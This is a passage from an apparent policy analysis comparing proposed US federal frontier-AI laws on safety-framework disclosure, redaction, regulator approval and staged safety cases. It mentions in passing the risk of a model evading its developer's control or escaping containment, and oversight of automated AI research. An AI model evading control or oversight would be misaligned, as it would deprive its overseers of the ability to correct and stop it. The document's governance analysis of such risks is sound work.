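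Detail may also be missing because the company would rather not commit itself. Setting a limit on acceptable risk, for example, requires no new science, and publishing it would not help attackers. Someone would need the power to reject the plan, because neither more time nor a restricted audience would make the company commit. Stages and tiers can therefore settle much of the argument about what to publish and when, but not who decides whether a plan is good enough. Proposals for a US federal law differ most on that question.

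### Five proposals for a federal law

In July 2025, Anthropic suggested in its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* that the largest developers should have to publish a safety framework and certify that they follow it. Dean Ball (2025) turned a similar idea into a full statute in his draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. The blueprint in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) adds yearly audits and government testing. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed minimum federal standards in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Anthropic's later proposal is a draft bill that it gave to a few congressional offices and that Politico published on 16 October 2026.

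| Proposal | What the public sees | What others see | Who judges adequacy | How standards rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Framework, system cards, and the company's statement that it complies | No required filing | The company | No set procedure |
| Ball | Framework, with reasons for redactions | Optional confidential annex, with no duty to file it | Nobody directly; the Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty to publish | The Commission can make narrow rules and adopt technical guidance |
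| OpenAI | Framework, model reports, and the results of government tests | Auditors check compliance; the government receives data on automated AI research | A federal centre gives advice, and the company decides | The centre develops standards as it gains capacity |
| ARI | Framework, system cards and regular risk reports | Government examiners inspect the company; quarterly filings cover automated AI research | The federal regulator | Regular reviews, with no reduction in safety margins |
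| Anthropic, 2026 | Test findings | Evaluators the company may pay warn the government of imminent danger | A federal judge decides whether to block a model | Congress has to change the law |

### Publishing without a judge

In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic argued that legal requirements should start light and adapt as companies and governments agree on good practice. Agreeing on standards and tests could take "months to years", it said, and rigid rules would soon be out of date. It added that a law would stop developers from withdrawing disclosures that were voluntary at the time.

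This applies staging to regulation itself, but Anthropic did not name a date or a body for the next stage. It also proposed a 30-day "right to cure", which normally lets a company correct a violation before it faces a penalty. That is reasonable for a missing page, but not for a model released without the promised safeguards, because a later correction can't undo what users have already done with the model.

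Ball asks for more detail. A framework would have to give capability thresholds, explain how the company measures them, and set criteria for stopping training or deployment. The company could move sensitive details to a "confidential technical annex" if it described what kind of material it had withheld and why.

But Ball's draft does not require the company to send the annex to anyone. The company has to keep an unredacted copy for five years, as in California, so the Federal Trade Commission might see it only during an investigation. The draft requires the company to log and explain changes to the separate document on how a model should behave, but not changes to the safety framework, so readers would have to find any weakened safety commitments themselves.

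The case for Ball's approach is that courts can apply a general duty of reasonable care to a technology that changes too fast for fixed rules. A published framework could show a court what the company knew and promised. But a lawsuit usually follows an injury, so it is a poor remedy for a catastrophe. Ball would also bar states for three years from enforcing certain new duties on developers, including duties to disclose safety assessments.

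### Testing without a veto

OpenAI would give the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would test the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

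OpenAI argues that a new institution should take on duties gradually and that several evaluators are better than one gatekeeper. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), the company also prefers civilian oversight, whereas the White House had just put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz took a "glass half full view" of OpenAI's warning that AI is starting to accelerate its own development, but thought it understated the problem.

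Khan (2026) gives the most detailed criticism in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title. Khan considers public disclosure the easiest part to enact, because companies and existing laws already provide templates. But a developer would write the framework, report on its own compliance and choose what to redact, on grounds Khan calls "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The yearly audit would check whether the company had followed its plan, but not whether it had redacted too much.

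Khan's remedy is a fixed list of what each report must contain, a full copy for the regulator, and someone to rule on disputed redactions. The regulator would then be the reader that Ball's annex lacks.

Tiers would not fix the blueprint's other main weakness, which is that several duties depend on tests nobody has developed. For example, there is no agreed way to measure how close AI is to improving itself without people. OpenAI wants a federal framework, once in place, to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress cancels the state laws before the federal tests work, neither state nor federal law will protect the public.

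### A regulator that judges the plan

ARI separates the question of whether a developer follows its plan from whether the plan is good enough, which an ordinary audit can confuse. Accredited private firms might eventually help answer the first, but the government would always answer the second.

The rules would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have begun or finished training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. Each developer would have to publish a framework that covers five kinds of risk, with thresholds stated as model behaviour or test results. The developer would also have to say when it would stop development or deployment.

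The regulator would update the minimum standards regularly, using company practice, government analysis and independent research. It could relax a technical rule if the science improved, but could not accept a lower margin of safety than before.

ARI would keep most details about automated AI research confidential. Companies would report measures such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that people check every quarter, and major changes within four business days. The public would get summaries only of the information on safety, testing and oversight. A company could not be punished for a truthful disclosure alone, which should reduce the fear that admitting a lapse will bring a fine.

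ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is a fair criticism of California's law, but it overlooks the European Code's requirement for a "state-of-the-art" framework.

Under ARI's rising standards, the regulator may make a stronger safeguard compulsory once a company proves that it works. A leading company might welcome this because its rivals would have to catch up, but a cautious one might keep quiet about what it can do. The rule against lower safety margins also works only if the regulator can measure those margins, which is often impossible today. ARI limits the damage from a bad rule by ending the whole system after nine years unless Congress renews it.

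### The reaction to Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's 2026 draft goes well beyond its 2025 proposal. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent danger. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

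The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports several objections:

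- Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.
- The judge would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but would have no instruction to consider the harm of leaving it in use, as Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out.
- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Many state laws would lapse too, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

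Hashim also praises the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the bar for using that power must not be so high that the government can never meet it. He promised clearer language on state powers, and said Anthropic was working on rules for evaluators and on ways to stop developers from seeking out a lenient one.

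Mowshowitz welcomed the power to halt a company's internal use of a model. But he thought the government should be able to stop a dangerous model immediately and argue about it in court afterwards, because some AI accidents may be irreversible.

Anthropic had a recent reason to worry about abuse of power, because in June the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. ARI, which wants a strong regulator, also complains that the administration has been preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". A clear legal standard could therefore protect both the company from arbitrary decisions and the public from dangerous models, though Anthropic's draft does more to protect the company.

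Anthropic had shown the draft bill to selected offices, and the public could criticise it only because somebody leaked it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised changes within days. The promise has not yet produced a better bill, but it followed public criticism much more directly than most changes to company frameworks have.

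### What is happening in Congress?

The FRONTIER Act began as a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 with a public inbox for comments. A supporter's post, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, called the draft the best-drafted federal AI bill to date. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

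Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revision that would preserve state laws that are more protective. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

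Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump could veto a bill. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

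The argument over state laws is partly about staging. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, criticised the House bill's original three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, answered that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports both views. Trahan's revision would let states respond to new dangers, but companies might still face different rules in different states.

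### Demanding more as the risk rises

A law could accept a rough plan while a company's models are weak and require a thorough one before those models become dangerous. This would preserve most of the benefit Karnofsky sees in early drafts. It would also meet the critics' main demand, that nobody rely on an unfinished plan to justify a serious risk.

OpenAI moved towards this position in September 2026 by calling for safety cases before further frontier training. Its June blueprint had placed the main government test later, before public release. An earlier check makes sense because the Hugging Face breach happened during a test.

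Tying the requirement to training also avoids an argument about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. But a developer would have to write a full safety case even for a training run that posed little danger. Someone would also still have to reject poor safety cases, or the requirement would only produce more paperwork.

A capability threshold is more selective, but a company has to begin the work well before its models reach it. Suppose a law sets the threshold at tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours, and that writing and reviewing a safety argument takes six months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, during that time. The company must start when its models can do tasks of about 35 hours. If the length doubles every 89 days, the company must start at about 24 hours.

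Both points are above 16 hours, where METR's measurements become unreliable, so a company could not be sure when its model had reached them. It is safer to require the full argument whenever a company can't show that its model is below the starting point. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Under this rule, companies will sometimes have to do substantial work for a harmless model. But they will have no incentive to leave a question unanswered, provided that someone outside the company checks the answer.

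### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below illustrates how one developer could combine stages and tiers. Nobody has proposed it in this form, and the lengths of time are rough guesses.

| When | What the public sees | What the regulator and an external reviewer see | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | A draft plan, with a few firm commitments and a dated list of gaps | A confidential annex containing every withheld passage | Keep its existing safeguards and obey the firm commitments |
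| Days 1–30 | The draft, open for comment | The annex, so they can check the redactions | Strengthen safeguards if necessary, but not weaken them |
| Day 75 | The final plan, the comments, and reasons for accepting or rejecting the main proposals | An updated annex | Follow the final plan |
| Each date on the list of gaps | The missing section, or a notice that it is late | The evidence behind the new section | Follow a stricter temporary rule if the section is late |
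| At least 60 days before a model is likely to cross a threshold | A summary of the safety argument, followed by the reviewer's opinion | The full argument and evidence | Wait for the regulator's approval before crossing the threshold |

The firm commitments should be ones the company can already keep. For example, it could promise to report serious incidents within four business days and not to cross a threshold without an approved safety argument. It should also state how much risk it will accept.

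The list of gaps would distinguish unfinished work from secrets. A few entries might look like this:

| What the draft lacks | Reason | When it will appear | Protection until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold for harmful persuasion | Unfinished | Day 180 | Outside experts test each new model for persuasion before release |
| An estimate of how often the weapons filter fails | Unfinished | Day 120 | No new customers receive exemptions from the filter |
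| The filter's exact rules | Secret | Not planned | The reviewer says publicly whether the rules match the company's description |
| Details of a security flaw | Secret until repaired | 90 days after the repair | The regulator checks the temporary defences |

These labels would let the regulator easily check whether the company is being honest. Every passage the company labels secret must appear in the annex, and if one is missing, the company has passed off unfinished work as confidential.

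The temporary rules should slow a company's products down a little, even if the company complains, because otherwise it would lose nothing by leaving the gaps open. Critics might reply that 75 days is a long time to operate under a rough plan. The ban on weakening safeguards makes that wait safer for a company that already has good protections, but not for a new company with hardly any. A new company should therefore not be allowed to train its first frontier model until it has adopted a final plan.

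### Where the schedule could fail

A weak regulator could miss its deadlines or approve arguments it doesn't understand. Khan estimates that an early version of the House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects the main shortage to be of experts, whom AI companies can pay more. But there are only about five leading developers, so a fairly small team of government examiners might be enough.

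The rule for when the regulator misses a deadline matters as much as the budget. OpenAI would let the company release its model, which makes the check weakest when the regulator is busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension. Unlimited extensions would let an understaffed agency block a model without giving a reason. One compromise would allow a single extension, after which the company could proceed only if an independent reviewer publicly accepted its safety argument. The government could still ask a court to intervene.

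Companies could also keep pushing back the dates on the list of gaps. The temporary rules would discourage this only if following them cost more than finishing the work. Governments can delay as well. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. A law should therefore contain a simple temporary definition that applies until the regulator writes a better one.

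Excessive redaction may be harder to prevent. A regulator could force a company to publish more, but officials may hesitate because they are much more likely to be blamed if an attacker uses the published information than if they keep too much secret. The law could reduce this problem by listing facts that companies may never redact, such as their limits on acceptable risk, capability thresholds and the kinds of attacker their security should stop. Examiners would still need to interview staff and inspect internal records to find anything missing from both the public plan and the annex.

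The hardest case is a company that follows every step and still can't make a convincing safety argument. Under the schedule it would have to stop, even if a competitor was about to build the same model. Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause because it feared this situation. A federal law would reduce the pressure by stopping American competitors at the same threshold, but it would not stop a developer in another country.
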